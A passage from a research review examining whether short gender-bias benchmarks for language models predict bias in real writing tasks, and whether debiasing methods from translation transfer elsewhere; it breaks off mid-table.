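Bolzoni and Capraro point out that in some experiments people are also more willing to sacrifice a man than a woman. The models may have learned this from human writing, but the study can't show where the pattern comes from.

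### Why one bias score would mislead

Judgements don't always favour women. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models rated job candidates on a ten-point scale. Women's ratings averaged 7.53 when the advertisement used communal language and 6.72 when it used agentic language. The wording made no significant difference to men's ratings.

If a model treats women as warm and less in control, that single stereotype could lead it to give a woman both a weaker reference and more sympathy in a quarrel. Sharma and colleagues' ratings fit this explanation. When the second person in a conflict was changed to a woman, the models rated her as more vulnerable and more deserving of sympathy, but also as having less control over the situation. The shifts were about half a point or less on a ten-point scale. No study has tested the same model on both letters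 and quarrels to see whether the two biases increase and decrease together.

An overall score could hide biases in opposite directions. If a model favoured men by ten points in letters and women by ten points in disputes, its average bias would be zero, although it would treat people unequally in both tasks. A masculine default in translation shows which gender a model guesses, but not whom it would praise or blame. Neither Si and colleagues nor Sharma and colleagues tested translation, so there is no evidence that a model that translates fairly also judges fairly.

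### When different answers are appropriate

Some differences between replies may be justified. A man's physical threat to a woman may, on average, be more dangerous than a woman's to a man, so a sterner warning could be reasonable. If danger explained the GAMA-Bench results, the gap between replies should be largest for violence and small for conflicts about money or privacy.

The data only partly support this. The severity gap is largest for minor violence, at 0.49 points, compared with 0.34 to 0.43 for the other intimate conflicts. But the gap in full blame is smallest for violence, at 19 points, and largest for invasions of privacy, at 26. Physical danger can't easily explain why men are more often judged entirely at fault for reading a partner's messages.

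A more direct test would address the supposed reason in the prompt. If both versions state that the two people are equally strong and that neither has a history of violence, a gap based on danger should shrink. If it stays the same, gender itself is probably affecting the model's answers. Researchers can also include questions where the answers should differ, such as medical ones, to check that the answers of a model with no gap still change when gender is relevant.

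Asking the model for its reasons is less informative. In Sharma and colleagues' study, when the model rated the harm to a woman higher, it often also switched to blaming the poster. But the events were identical in both versions, so the higher rating may be part of the bias rather than a justification for the switch.

One objection to comparing replies to users is that someone who writes informally may want an informal email. Van Koevering and Field argue that a document's style should suit its audience, not match the style of the request, and they note that GPT-4 already does this with politeness. Researchers could state the recipient and the desired tone in both requests, since a user who asks for a formal letter to a bank should get one whether or not the request includes "maybe".

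The objection is weakest for reference letters, because the two versions of a biography describe the same career and the reader wants to know how well the person did the job. Someone could defend calling both candidates warm, or calling both leaders, but nothing in the record justifies using one word for the woman and the other for the man.

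## Does a low score on a short test predict low bias in real use?

A company that wants the least biased model for writing letters or stories could score thousands of each model's outputs, but a short test is much cheaper. A short test scores a single word, choice or probability from a constructed prompt, as WinoMT does with the gender of a translated noun. A realistic-use test scores the text a model writes for a task people actually give it. The short test is a good substitute only if both tests rank models in roughly the same order.

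Researchers first studied this problem with word embeddings. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, deliberately made embeddings more or less biased, for example by moving "she" closer to or further from "housekeeper". They then checked whether bias in programs built on those embeddings changed in the same direction. Across hundreds of models for coreference and hate speech detection, they found no reliable correlation. The clearest link was in coreference, where both tests concerned jobs, but it appeared with only one of two kinds of embedding.

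Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the two tests in each pair had mostly measured different biases. After matching the words used in the tests, they found that scores on the word-embedding tests had moderate to high correlations with scores on some application tests and little or none with others. The 2020 study also covered only programs that label text, not programs that write it.

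### Two short tests and three real tasks

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, made the comparison for models that write. They used two short tests:

- **WinoBias questions.** The model reads a sentence such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and answers who "he" is. The score uses the probability it gives to the right job, over 3,160 sentences.
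- **Sentence completion.** The model reads an opening such as "accountant is", and the researchers add up the probabilities of 11 male words and 11 female words as the next word.

To test realistic use, the researchers asked for a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do a certain job, a short paragraph about a worker, written for someone learning English, and a user persona. A user persona is a sketch of an imaginary customer that product designers use to think about whom they are designing for.

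The prompts covered 40 jobs, half of them done mostly by women. Three sizes of Llama 2 generated 30 texts for each job and task, and four sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM generated 64. The researchers discarded texts without gendered pronouns. They counted a remaining text as about a man if more than half of its gendered pronouns were masculine, and otherwise as about a woman.

The researchers calculated three scores. Two of them work like Feng and colleagues' stereotype and balance scores: stereotype is positive when a model follows each job's majority gender, and skew is positive when it writes about more men than women. The third, neutrality, averages the size of the gap between men and women. If $p_o^m$ and $p_o^f$ are their shares for job $o$, and $O$ is the number of jobs, then

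$$\text{Neutrality} = \frac{1}{O}\sum_o |p_o^m - p_o^f|$$

A high neutrality score means a model is far from neutral, despite the name. If a model follows the gender stereotype for every job, making every carpenter a man and every nurse a woman, it scores 1 on stereotype and neutrality but 0 on skew. If it makes everyone a woman, it scores 0 on stereotype, 1 on neutrality and −1 on skew. On the short tests, the stereotype score came from WinoBias, and the neutrality and skew scores came from sentence completion.

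Among the three Llama 2 models, the 13-billion-parameter one was the least biased on every short-test score. On three real tasks, each measured with three scores, it was the least biased in only two of the nine comparisons. Picking one of the three models at random would identify the least biased one in about three of the nine.

The published version, *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025), adds GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B, but the researchers couldn't read next-word probabilities from either, so the comparison with short tests still covers only seven models. It also drops the WinoBias questions and takes the stereotype score from sentence completion. In this version, the 13-billion-parameter model is the least biased Llama in three of the nine comparisons. Among all seven models, the one with the least bias on the short test is not the least biased in any of the nine.

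The table shows the rank correlations between the short test and each real task.

| | Bedtime stories | Personas | Language exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | −0.07 | −0.25 | 0.18 |
| Skew | 0.57 | 0.54 | −0.39 |
| Stereotype | 0.36 | −0.36 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. Scores on the real tasks are barely correlated with each other either. Averaged over the three scores, the correlation is 0.04 between stories and personas, 0.06 between stories and language exercises, and 0.18 between personas and language exercises. Someone who needs personas would therefore gain little by choosing a model for low bias in its bedtime stories.

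### How much can seven models show?

Seven models are too few to show that two tests are unrelated. An approximate 95% range for a correlation $r$ measured on $n$ models is

$$\tanh\left(\tanh^{-1} r \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

With only seven models, a measured correlation of 0.12 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.8. A correlation would have to reach 0.79 to be statistically significant. The models also come from only two families, so they vary less than seven unrelated models would.

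The score of zero out of nine is also weak evidence. If the nine comparisons were independent, choosing at random among seven models each time would produce the same score about a quarter of the time.

Another problem is that Lum and colleagues treat the lowest skew or stereotype score as the least biased, even when it is negative. A model that made 90% of its characters women would have a skew of −0.8 and rank as less biased than a balanced model. Models often do write more women than men in stories about work. The skew correlations still show whether models that lean towards men in one test also do so in another, but they don't show which model leans least in either direction.

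### Why a balanced model doesn't score zero

The neutrality score counts chance differences as bias, a flaw that affects only the real tasks. If a model is equally likely to make a carpenter a man or a woman, thirty stories will split exactly 15–15 only about one time in seven. A 17–13 split gives a difference of 4/30, or 0.13. Because the formula uses the size of the difference but not its direction, these chance differences never cancel out across jobs.

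The size of the effect follows from the statistics of coin tosses. If $\hat{p}$ is the measured share of men in $n$ texts, the difference between the shares of men and women is $2\hat{p} - 1$. For a balanced model this has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of

$$2\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean 0 is its standard deviation times $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so the expected neutrality score is about

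$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}$$

A balanced model would score 0.146 on average with 30 texts and 0.100 with 64. (The exact binomial values are 0.144 and 0.099.) A balanced Llama 2 model would therefore score about 0.05 higher for bias than an equally balanced Flan-PaLM model, just because it wrote fewer texts. Discarding texts without pronouns raises these averages further. In sentence completion, the researchers read the probabilities directly, so a balanced model scores exactly 0.

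Sampling also shrinks small differences between models' scores. With 30 texts per job, a model with a true gap of 0.10 in every job would score about 0.17 on average, barely above the balanced model's 0.15. This effect disappears when the gap is large. If three-quarters of a model's carpenters are men, the expected score is almost exactly the true 0.50.

Skew and stereotype have no such floor, because chance errors in opposite directions offset each other across jobs. With 40 jobs and 30 texts for each, their standard error is at most about 0.03. Sampling noise therefore can't easily explain why these scores rank models differently in different tasks, unless the models' scores are very close. The three Llama 2 models also wrote the same number of texts, so the floor doesn't favour any of them.

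The neutrality correlations deserve less weight than the other six. The practical warning still holds, since neither version gives a buyer reason to trust the short test. But the results don't show that the tests are unrelated, and a moderate correlation could easily have been missed.

### The same jobs, if not the same models

An appendix to the published version contains more encouraging evidence. For each Llama 2 model, Lum and colleagues ranked the 40 jobs by skew in the short test and again in each real task. These are the correlations when they averaged the results over ten wordings of every prompt:

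| | Bedtime stories | Personas | Language exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

All nine correlations are positive, and each is significant at the 5% level with 40 jobs. The short test therefore gives a fair idea of which jobs a model will give to women, even if it can't identify the least biased model. In both kinds of test, housekeepers and receptionists were among the most female jobs, and carpenters and construction workers were among the most male. The short test made lawyers and bakers look more male, relative to other jobs, than the longer texts did.

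Lum and colleagues describe the job-level correlations as mostly close to zero. That is true of their whole table, which also compares a single wording of one test with the ten-wording average of the other. For skew, these mixed comparisons are mostly near or below zero. This is odd because the ten wordings include the original one, and the original wordings of the two tests also correlate positively with each other for all three models.

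### Do newer models behave the same way?

In *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation*, Jin, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared a short test with storytelling in ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They started from BBQ, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions about two people from different groups. In one example, a man and a woman have both left graduate school, one to start a family and the other for a job with an uncle. The text doesn't specify who left for which reason, so the right answer to a question about who changed career is "unknown".

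In the storytelling test, the models continued the story, and GPT-4 judged whether "one" was the woman in the result. The researchers also swapped the order in which the story introduced the two people, so that a model that assigned the roles by order alone would not look biased. The bias score is the share of stereotyped outcomes minus the share of counter-stereotyped ones.

All ten models favoured the stereotype when they told stories, by 10 to 18 percentage points in English and 12 to 25 in Korean. But their bias scores on the multiple-choice test were essentially unrelated to their scores in the stories in English, and slightly negatively related in Korean. Within a family of models, the more capable ones tended to have lower bias scores on the questions and higher ones in the stories. The results combine many kinds of bias, including age and religion, so they are only indirect evidence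 about gender.

*GenderBench* (Pikuliak, 2025) covers only gender, with 19 measures for 12 models from early 2025. Two of the tests use the same stereotyped statements. In the multiple-choice test, the model selects whether men, women or neither are more likely to say "I am emotional". In the writing test, it creates a character whose motto is that sentence. In a third test, the model writes profiles of characters with particular jobs. The table shows five of the models, and higher numbers mean more bias.

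| Model | Multiple choice: stereotype | Mottoes: stereotype | Job profiles: stereotype | Job profiles: imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.84 | 0.08 |

Across all 12 models, the rank correlation between the published scores for the multiple-choice test and those for the characters based on the same statements is −0.74 (95% range about −0.9 to −0.3). A buyer who picked the model with the best multiple-choice score would therefore tend to get one that writes more stereotyped characters than most.

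The option to answer "neither" probably explains part of this. A model can learn to pick the neutral option in a quiz, but when it writes about a character, it usually needs a pronoun. That could remove a positive correlation, though it doesn't explain a negative one. The short test's design also matters. Stereotype scores from BBQ, which *GenderBench* also includes, have weak positive correlations of about 0.2 to 0.4 with the three writing tests.

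Stereotype scores from the three writing tests agree with each other much better than those from Lum and colleagues' tasks did, with correlations from 0.65 to 0.88. The third test asks for a character with a given trait, such as "nurturing". But all three prompts ask for help with a character profile, so they differ far less than a bedtime story and a language exercise do.

Even within one task, the choice of score can reverse the ranking of the models. In the job profiles, the models closest to an even split of men and women had the highest stereotype scores, with a rank correlation of −0.93. The same trade-off appeared in translation, though the default there was masculine rather than feminine as in the job profiles.

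Changing only the answer format can also change how models rank on bias. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Mistral 7B was the most biased of three models when it had to choose an answer and the least biased when it answered freely.

### Three ways to score, three rankings

Much of the disagreement could come from comparing tests that differ in length, subject and size. Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025), in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, tried to remove those differences. They ranked five models using three common methods and kept the kind of bias the same. For gender, the methods were:

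- **Question answering.** The model answers BBQ questions, and more correct answers count as less bias.
- **An AI judge.** The model responds to about 350 loaded questions, such as "Why do women tend to be too dramatic?", and another model rates the answers for bias.
- **Sentiment.** The model completes prompts that differ only in the person's gender, and a classifier compares how positive the results are.

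Flan-T5-XL, the oldest of the five models, ranked first in the AI judge's ratings and last on sentiment. The judge's ratings were sometimes hard to defend. Flan answered "They are competitive" when asked why men are obsessed with sports, and passed with 7 out of 10. A Llama model gave a longer answer about historical, social and psychological factors and failed with 5, possibly because the answer repeated the word "obsession".

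The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, was also one of the five models ranked, so it rated its own answers. BBQ accuracy mixes bias with reading comprehension, since a model can get a question wrong without following a stereotype. The study also covers only five models and reports no rank correlations. Its examples are more useful than its rankings because they show how a scoring method can score a blunt stereotype better than a careful answer.

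### Hiring, loans and admissions

In decisions about people, by contrast, the direction of the bias is consistent, though its size varies. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on deciding whom to interview for a software job, whose loan to approve and whom to admit to university. The researchers used a program to change one attribute of each applicant at a time, such as gender, and checked whether the decisions changed.

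They were looking for hidden biases, so they counted an effect only if the model rarely gave that attribute as a reason in its written reasoning. The table shows each model's largest hidden gender effect, in percentage points in favour of women. A dash means they found none.

| Model | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 3.7 | 2.2 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
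| GPT-4.1 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.1 | – | – |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.0 | – | – |
| Gemma 3 12B | – | 2.1 | – |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | – | 2.1 | – |

The program often tested gender in several ways, such as changing a name or a pronoun. All 22 gender effects it detected favoured women. But the two models with the largest effects in hiring showed none in the other tasks, so a test that covered only loans would not have detected bias in either model.

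In many of the cases marked with a dash, gender did affect the model's decisions, but the model mentioned gender often enough that the researchers excluded the result. Grok, for example, regularly commented on applicants' demographics. The table therefore isn't enough to rank the models properly. The study also used only one job, so it doesn't show whether the same models would favour women who apply to be carpenters or nurses.

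### Do translation scores predict anything else?

No published study appears to have correlated WinoMT scores with bias in stories, letters or advice for the same models. This is the largest gap in the evidence on whether model rankings carry over from one task to another, and the indirect evidence doesn't fill it.

The WinoBias questions in the first version of Lum and colleagues' paper are the most similar to a translation test, because WinoMT reuses the WinoBias sentences. Kocmi and colleagues note that coreference programs had shown a stereotype gap on these sentences before anyone translated them. The Llama 2 model with the best WinoBias score did not have the lowest stereotype score in any of the three real tasks. But these are only three comparisons among three models, and a random choice would miss the model with the lowest stereotype score in all three tasks about 30% of the time.

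*HALF* compares translation with news summaries, but this comparison also can't show whether a low score on a short test predicts low bias in real use, because the summaries' inclusion scores were too close to zero to rank the models.

The best evidence that findings carry over from translation is about stereotypes, not models. For *Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders* (2023), Pikuliak, Hrckova and colleagues had translators write 3,565 English sentences, such as "I am emotional", grouped under 16 stereotypes. Four systems translated the sentences into up to nine Slavic languages, which usually have to show the speaker's gender. The researchers also gave the English sentences to language models and measured whether "he" or "she" was the more likely speaker.

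The 16 stereotypes ranked in a very similar order, from most feminine to most masculine, in both experiments. Sentences about beauty were among the most feminine and sentences about leadership among the most masculine. In translation, beauty was the most feminine stereotype in 31 of 32 combinations of system and language. But the translation systems and the language models were different programs, so the study can't show whether a model with less stereotyped output in one task also has less stereotyped output in the other.

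There is also reason to expect WinoMT rankings to transfer poorly. *Target-Agnostic Gender-Aware Contrastive Learning for Mitigating Bias in Multilingual Machine Translation* (2023) reports a correlation of 0.98 between WinoMT accuracy and general translation quality across several multilingual systems. If that holds for chat models, ranking them by WinoMT accuracy mostly ranks them by translation skill. Such a ranking would predict bias in stories only if better translators also wrote less biased stories, and Jin and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. The stereotype gap has the same problem, because it also rose with translation quality (correlation 0.91).

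Researchers could do the missing study with existing test sentences. *GenderBench* bases its multiple-choice questions and its characters with mottoes on the statements that Pikuliak and colleagues wrote for translation, so researchers could give the same models all three tasks. They would need about 29 models, more than *GenderBench* covers, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5.

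## Do remedies that work in translation work elsewhere?

A remedy for biased translation can help with another task only if what it changes also matters there. Some remedies raise $c$, the rate at which a system follows a stated gender, or shift $m$, its default when the input states none. Others use neutral wording to avoid choosing a gender, or let the user choose. None of them directly targets unequal treatment, such as a weaker reference letter for a woman.

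### Balanced and gender-swapped training data

One approach is to change the text a model is trained on. For each sentence like "The surgeon washed his hands", a program adds a copy with "her", so that surgeons of both genders appear equally often. In English this mostly requires a list of word pairs. In Italian the program also has to change every article, adjective and participle that agrees with the word for "surgeon".

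Fine-tuning on counter-stereotypical sentences has a reasonable chance of working in other tasks, because a model's learned associations between jobs and genders can affect any task, but there is little evidence so far. Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) object in *Dual Debiasing* that translation systems fine-tuned this way became less useful for work unrelated to gender. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) applies gender-swapping to BERT and GPT-2, two early language models. Its tests of bias in practical tasks include guessing a person's job from a biography and judging how similar two sentences are, neither of which requires the model to write text.

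Balanced training data doesn't guarantee balanced writing either. OLMo 3 7B invented many more women after training on example answers that used male and female words almost equally. Swapping the gender in whole reference letters could plausibly reduce unequal treatment, because "kind" and "brilliant" would then describe women and men equally often. However, none of these studies tested letters.

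### Fine-tuning on targeted examples

Zahraei and Emami trained mBART-50 to write "one" when the text doesn't make clear who a pronoun refers to. They reworded 1,810 items about named people to get 5,430. On 1,914 test items, the fine-tuned model got 87.6% right, compared with 35.4% for the 2023 version of GPT-4 and 22.8% for Google Translate.

Where a stereotype could influence the choice, the share of neutral pronouns rose from 0.72% before fine-tuning to 93.37% after it.

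The new behavior carried over well to other languages. The model was highly accurate in Estonian and Azerbaijani, which were absent from the training items, and a version trained only on Indonesian still used a neutral pronoun 84.63% of the time. But this is transfer between languages within one task. Nearly all the items mention a woman and a man and then use a pronoun for one of them. A story about a single surgeon doesn't involve that choice between two people, and it would be hard to read if it called the surgeon "one" throughout.

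The training also made the Indonesian version about twice as accurate on items where the context implies the right pronoun. This effect might be more useful in other tasks, since a summariser also has to work out from context who "she" is, but Zahraei and Emami tested only translation.

The fine-tuning lowered the model's score on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, by 0.14 to 0.21 on ordinary sentences in all six languages. In a chat model, it could also weaken other abilities, such as writing letters and giving advice, so developers would need to check those too. Rescigno and colleagues suggest that their hand-annotated translations could serve as training data for a similar purpose, but they haven't tried it.

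### Offering both versions

If a sentence doesn't specify someone's gender, a translation system can show both a feminine and a masculine translation. *FairQE* (2026), a method for judging translation quality without gender bias, generates such alternatives by swapping individual words. It changes only words tied to a person whose gender is ambiguous in the source, and returns nothing when no swap is possible.

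Offering both a masculine and a feminine version suits a single sentence because the two differ in only a few words and the user often knows which is right. Someone who translates "I am happy" into Italian knows whether to choose "contento" or "contenta". But a text that mentions $n$ people whose gender is unspecified has $2^n$ possible versions, or $3^n$ if each person can also be neutral. With five people, that makes 32 or 243 versions.

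A long story has more characters, and the user can't look up the gender of an invented surgeon. Swapping words may not be enough to change a character's gender, since names, family relationships and parts of the plot can depend on it. The user would also have to read the story twice to choose between two versions.

It would be easier to set the main character's gender before the model writes the story. The program could ask the user, or pick a gender at random and add it to the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B followed a stated gender in nearly every story, so developers should be able to get almost any mix of main characters they want. This would not control the genders of minor characters or make the descriptions of women and men more equal. For advice, offering one answer for women and another for men would build unequal treatment into the product.

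### Neutral wording

*Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can write neutral translations, and whether they do so only when appropriate. Its benchmark, mGeNTE, has 1,500 English sentences from European Parliament debates for each target language (Italian, Spanish, German and Greek). Half the sentences leave gender open and half state it. Each has a gendered and a neutral reference translation.

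Five open models first labelled each sentence as needing a gendered or a neutral translation, then translated it. The labels were good (average F1 of 0.88 to 0.94), and the translations were reliable when the English stated a gender. But when the English didn't specify a gender, models often labelled the sentence neutral and then gave it a gendered translation. In many cases the label and the translation agreed less often than chance. Qwen 2.5 72B, the largest model, did best overall. Results were weaker in Italian and Greek than in German and Spanish. Detailed instructions helped, especially for larger models.

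The difficulty is understandable, because there are often several ways to make a sentence neutral. When three translators neutralised the same sentences, they all chose the same solution in only 9% to 15% of cases. For "pensioners", the Italian translators wrote "people in retirement", "pensioned people" and "those who receive a pension".

Neutral wording can also remove information that the source states. One mGeNTE sentence begins "we women are those who suffer most in war zones". To neutralise it, one Italian translator wrote "persone come me" (people like me) and one German translator wrote only "wir" (we). Neither version misgenders anyone, but the claim is no longer about women. Other translators avoided this with phrases such as "people of feminine gender", which are grammatically neutral but still refer to women.

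A test that checks only for wrong genders will miss this kind of loss. Under the published instructions, mGeNTE's AI judge counts a neutral phrase as correct even if the English states a gender, so a translation can pass when it neutralises one mention of a woman and makes another feminine.

The generic masculine also appears when a model writes Italian or German without translating, so neutral wording is useful there too. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025) includes a task in which models rewrite Italian text in gender-neutral language. Llama 3.1 70B changed "i politici" (the politicians) to "le persone con ruoli politici" (people with political roles). Minerva-7B, whose training included Italian text from the start, mostly kept the masculine. In German, instructing Mistral 7B to write neutrally partly helped.

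In English, the loss of information is the bigger concern. A summary that changes "the women who complained" to "the staff who complained" may hide the point of the report. In *ProText*, the people whose gendered pronouns models replaced with "they" were counterexamples to stereotypes, such as male florists. In stories about animals, neutral wording does not change the gender imbalance among the remaining characters.

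### Instruction tuning

Manna and colleagues found that general instruction tuning made TowerInstruct much better at following pronouns than the models it came from. Summarizing and captioning also require following gender cues, so instruction tuning may help there too. Its effect on stereotypes is less encouraging.

*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) studied this with WinoBias sentences. For each of 40 jobs, it measured how much more often a model chose that job when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she". Instruction tuning reduced the bias somewhat, but the correlation across jobs between bias before and after tuning was above 0.98 for Mistral and Falcon.

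Tuning can reduce bias even when the correlation is this high, because a correlation measures the pattern across jobs and not the size of the bias. If a remedy halved the bias for every job, the correlation would be exactly 1. Llama 3 70B's average bias was 22.0% when the researchers compared the probabilities of two continuations and 9.9% when they asked the model to choose an answer, but the jobs' biases still had a correlation of at least 0.94.

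Job stereotypes persist in stories about work too. Sivakumar and colleagues also tried several prompts designed to reduce bias, but none worked consistently across models, tasks and social groups.

### Does debiasing for one task help with another?

An early direct test gave a disappointing result for gender. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) trained a model to predict people's jobs from their biographies. At the same time, they trained a second program to guess each person's gender from the first model's internal state, and adjusted the first model so that those guesses would fail. They then retrained the first model for coreference resolution without further debiasing.

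On WinoBias, the resulting model's stereotype gap was 9.27 points, compared with 10.54 without the debiasing step. Debiasing may have helped, but the debiased model's results varied by 1.4 points between runs. A model trained only on coreference had a gap of 8.04, so skipping the biographies worked at least as well. The study's positive overall conclusion is based mainly on tests of hate speech and toxicity detection, where debiasing carried over better.

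Limisiewicz and colleagues ran the most relevant test for translation. Their method edits a finished model's weights to remove the internal signals that link 219 jobs to a gender, and is meant to keep the signals for words like "king" and "queen". They based the edits either on English openings that call for a pronoun, such as "The salesperson laughed because", or on translation requests. They then tested ALMA-R, a translation model built from Llama 2 13B, on WinoMT.

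| Examples used for the edit | German: stereotype gap | German: masculine–feminine gap | Czech: stereotype gap | Czech: masculine–feminine gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5 | 3.7 | 26.3 | 2.1 |
| English pronouns | 28.5 | 11.1 | 21.2 | 7.9 |
| Translation into German | 14.4 | 3.3 | 15.1 | 21.6 |
| Translation into Czech | 24.3 | 6.2 | 17.2 | 14.6 |

The edit based on English pronouns reduced the stereotype gap by only 2.0 points in German and 5.1 in Czech, and it widened the gap between men and women in both languages. Edits based on translation reduced stereotypes more. For the German translation edit, the paper gives 14.4 in one table and 22.6 in another, but either figure would mean a larger reduction than the English pronoun edit achieved. The comparison changes the language of the examples as well as the task, so the weaker transfer may be due to either.

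Transfer was better between two English tasks. In Llama 2 13B, an edit based on pronouns reduced the WinoBias stereotype gap from 35.0 to 27.0 points. But in the edited layers it removed 54% to 69% of the stated-gender signal, along with about 99% of the stereotype signal. That is a serious drawback for any source-bound task, because a system that loses information about the gender of "king" and "queen" will also follow gender cues less well.

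Older methods that remove gender from individual word vectors also had modest effects in translation. In *Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks* (2024), the best combination of settings raised accuracy on counter-stereotypical WinoMT sentences from 57.7% to 61.9% in German and from 45.6% to 48.4% in Hebrew, but only from 41.0% to 41.2% in Russian. Applying the methods to the whole vocabulary produced garbled translations.

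### What happens in longer answers?

A newer approach, called steering, changes a model's internal state while it writes. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, used sentences about people to find a direction $v$ that separates feminine from masculine. If $h$ is the model's internal state, they change it to

$$h' = h + \lambda\,\text{proj}_v(h)$$

where $\text{proj}_v(h)$ is the part of $h$ that lies along $v$. Setting $\lambda$ to −1 removes that part, and −2 reverses it.

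On the task used to build it, this method cut Mistral Nemo's bias score from 0.65 to 0.02. But on a pronoun task with a small model, Qwen-1.8B, it undercorrected sentences that leaned towards "he". Making $\lambda$ stronger didn't help, because the neutral point differed between the two tasks. Recalculating that point from a third of the new task's examples made the method work better. With a similar adjustment, it also narrowed most of the differences between the jobs the model gave to people with women's and men's names. A remedy like this may therefore transfer, but only with data from the new task.

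Remedies can also work less well on longer texts. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes a way to replace the gender signal in Llama 2 7B. It worked very well for a single next word. When the researchers repeated it for every word of a longer text, small errors built up, the text became less fluent and the person's profession was lost more often. A gentler version avoided these problems, but a test on single words would not have revealed them.

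Several other studies report that debiasing carries over between tasks, though mostly from one short test to another. *Open-DeBias* (2025) trained models to answer questions with less bias and found that how they ranked stereotyped sentences also improved. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reduced bias both in question answering and on stereotyped sentences. *Dialz* (2025) comes closer to real use because it scores written replies. On 50 prompts designed to provoke gender stereotyping, steering based on pairs of sentences lowered the average stereotyping rating from 6.5 to 4.3 out of 10, though a prompt alone lowered it to 4.5.

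Findings conflict on whether reducing gender bias also reduces other biases. *Debias It Yourself* (2026) found that training against gender bias reduced other kinds too, but *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) found that reducing one kind often made others worse.

None of these studies debiased a model for translation and then examined its stories, letters or advice. The nearest evidence is from the reverse case, in which a remedy for bias in English pronouns lost much of its effect in translation.

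## How should a gender-bias test for another task be built?

A conventional translation system receives only a sentence to translate, so nothing in WinoMT's input mentions gender or bias. A chat model also needs a request, and the requests in bias tests are often unlike anything a user would write. The wording of the request and the required answer format can change the result a great deal and sometimes reverse it.

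### Prompts that look like tests

Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, asked six open models which pronoun suits a person with a given physical attribute, such as a moustache or long hair. The models, which included Llama 3.1 8B, Vicuna 13B and Qwen2.5 32B, answered in four formats.

| Format | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Completion | Continues from "There is a person with long hair." |
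| Association | Gives the word that comes to mind on hearing "long hair" |
| Multiple choice | Picks the next word from a list such as "He", "The", "Rabbit" and "She" |
| Sentence completion | Picks a whole sentence to follow the description |

The researchers varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it contained an instruction. In the completion format, for example, one prompt was just the description, another began "Complete the following description", and a third added "while inferring the described person's gender". The two formats with options don't work without an instruction, so 11 combinations of format and wording remained.

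To compare two wordings, they measured how far the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they" moved. If $P_1(g)$ and $P_2(g)$ are the shares of pronoun $g$ under the two wordings, then

$$\text{APD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{g}|P_1(g) - P_2(g)|$$

APD stands for absolute proportion difference. Suppose a model's shares are 70% "he", 20% "she" and 10% "they" with one prompt, and 30%, 25% and 45% with another. The differences are 40, 5 and 35 points, and the APD is half their sum, or 0.4. A score of 0 means the shares are the same with both prompts, and 1 means the two sets of pronouns don't overlap.

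Most models' scores averaged about 0.5 across all the changes of wording. Mentioning gender had a larger effect, around 0.6 for most models, than adding an instruction, which had a less consistent effect. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, where mentioning gender hardly changed the output. The score measures how much probability moved, and a model can move a lot of probability without changing which pronoun is most probable. A score of 0.5 therefore does not necessarily mean that the model's choice of pronoun changed in roughly half the cases, which is how Gao and Kreiss read it.

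When prompts looked more like a bias test, "they" consistently became more likely and "he" less likely, while the effect on "she" differed between models. Only 1.5% of the answers that began with "they" went on to state a gender, so the models weren't just postponing the choice. The effect looked larger when the researchers counted the pronouns that models wrote instead of reading the probabilities, since a small shift in probability can change which pronoun a model writes.

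Some of the wordings changed the task itself. One association prompt asks for "the word" that comes to mind, while its counterpart asks for "the gendered pronoun". The published multiple-choice templates also list different options, with "She" in the one without gender and "They" in the one with gender. If the experiment used those lists as printed, they would account for some of the rise in "they" in that format. They can't explain the completion results, where the model had no list to choose from.

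Gao and Kreiss made small changes to two existing bias tests. One asks a model to choose between women and men, for example by asking which group prefers a certain subject. They put "Gender Bias Test:" in front of each question and ran the test on Flan-T5, an older family of Google models. A positive score means the answers follow the stereotype.

| Model | First set: original | First set: with label | Second set: original | Second set: with label |
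|---|---|---|---|---|
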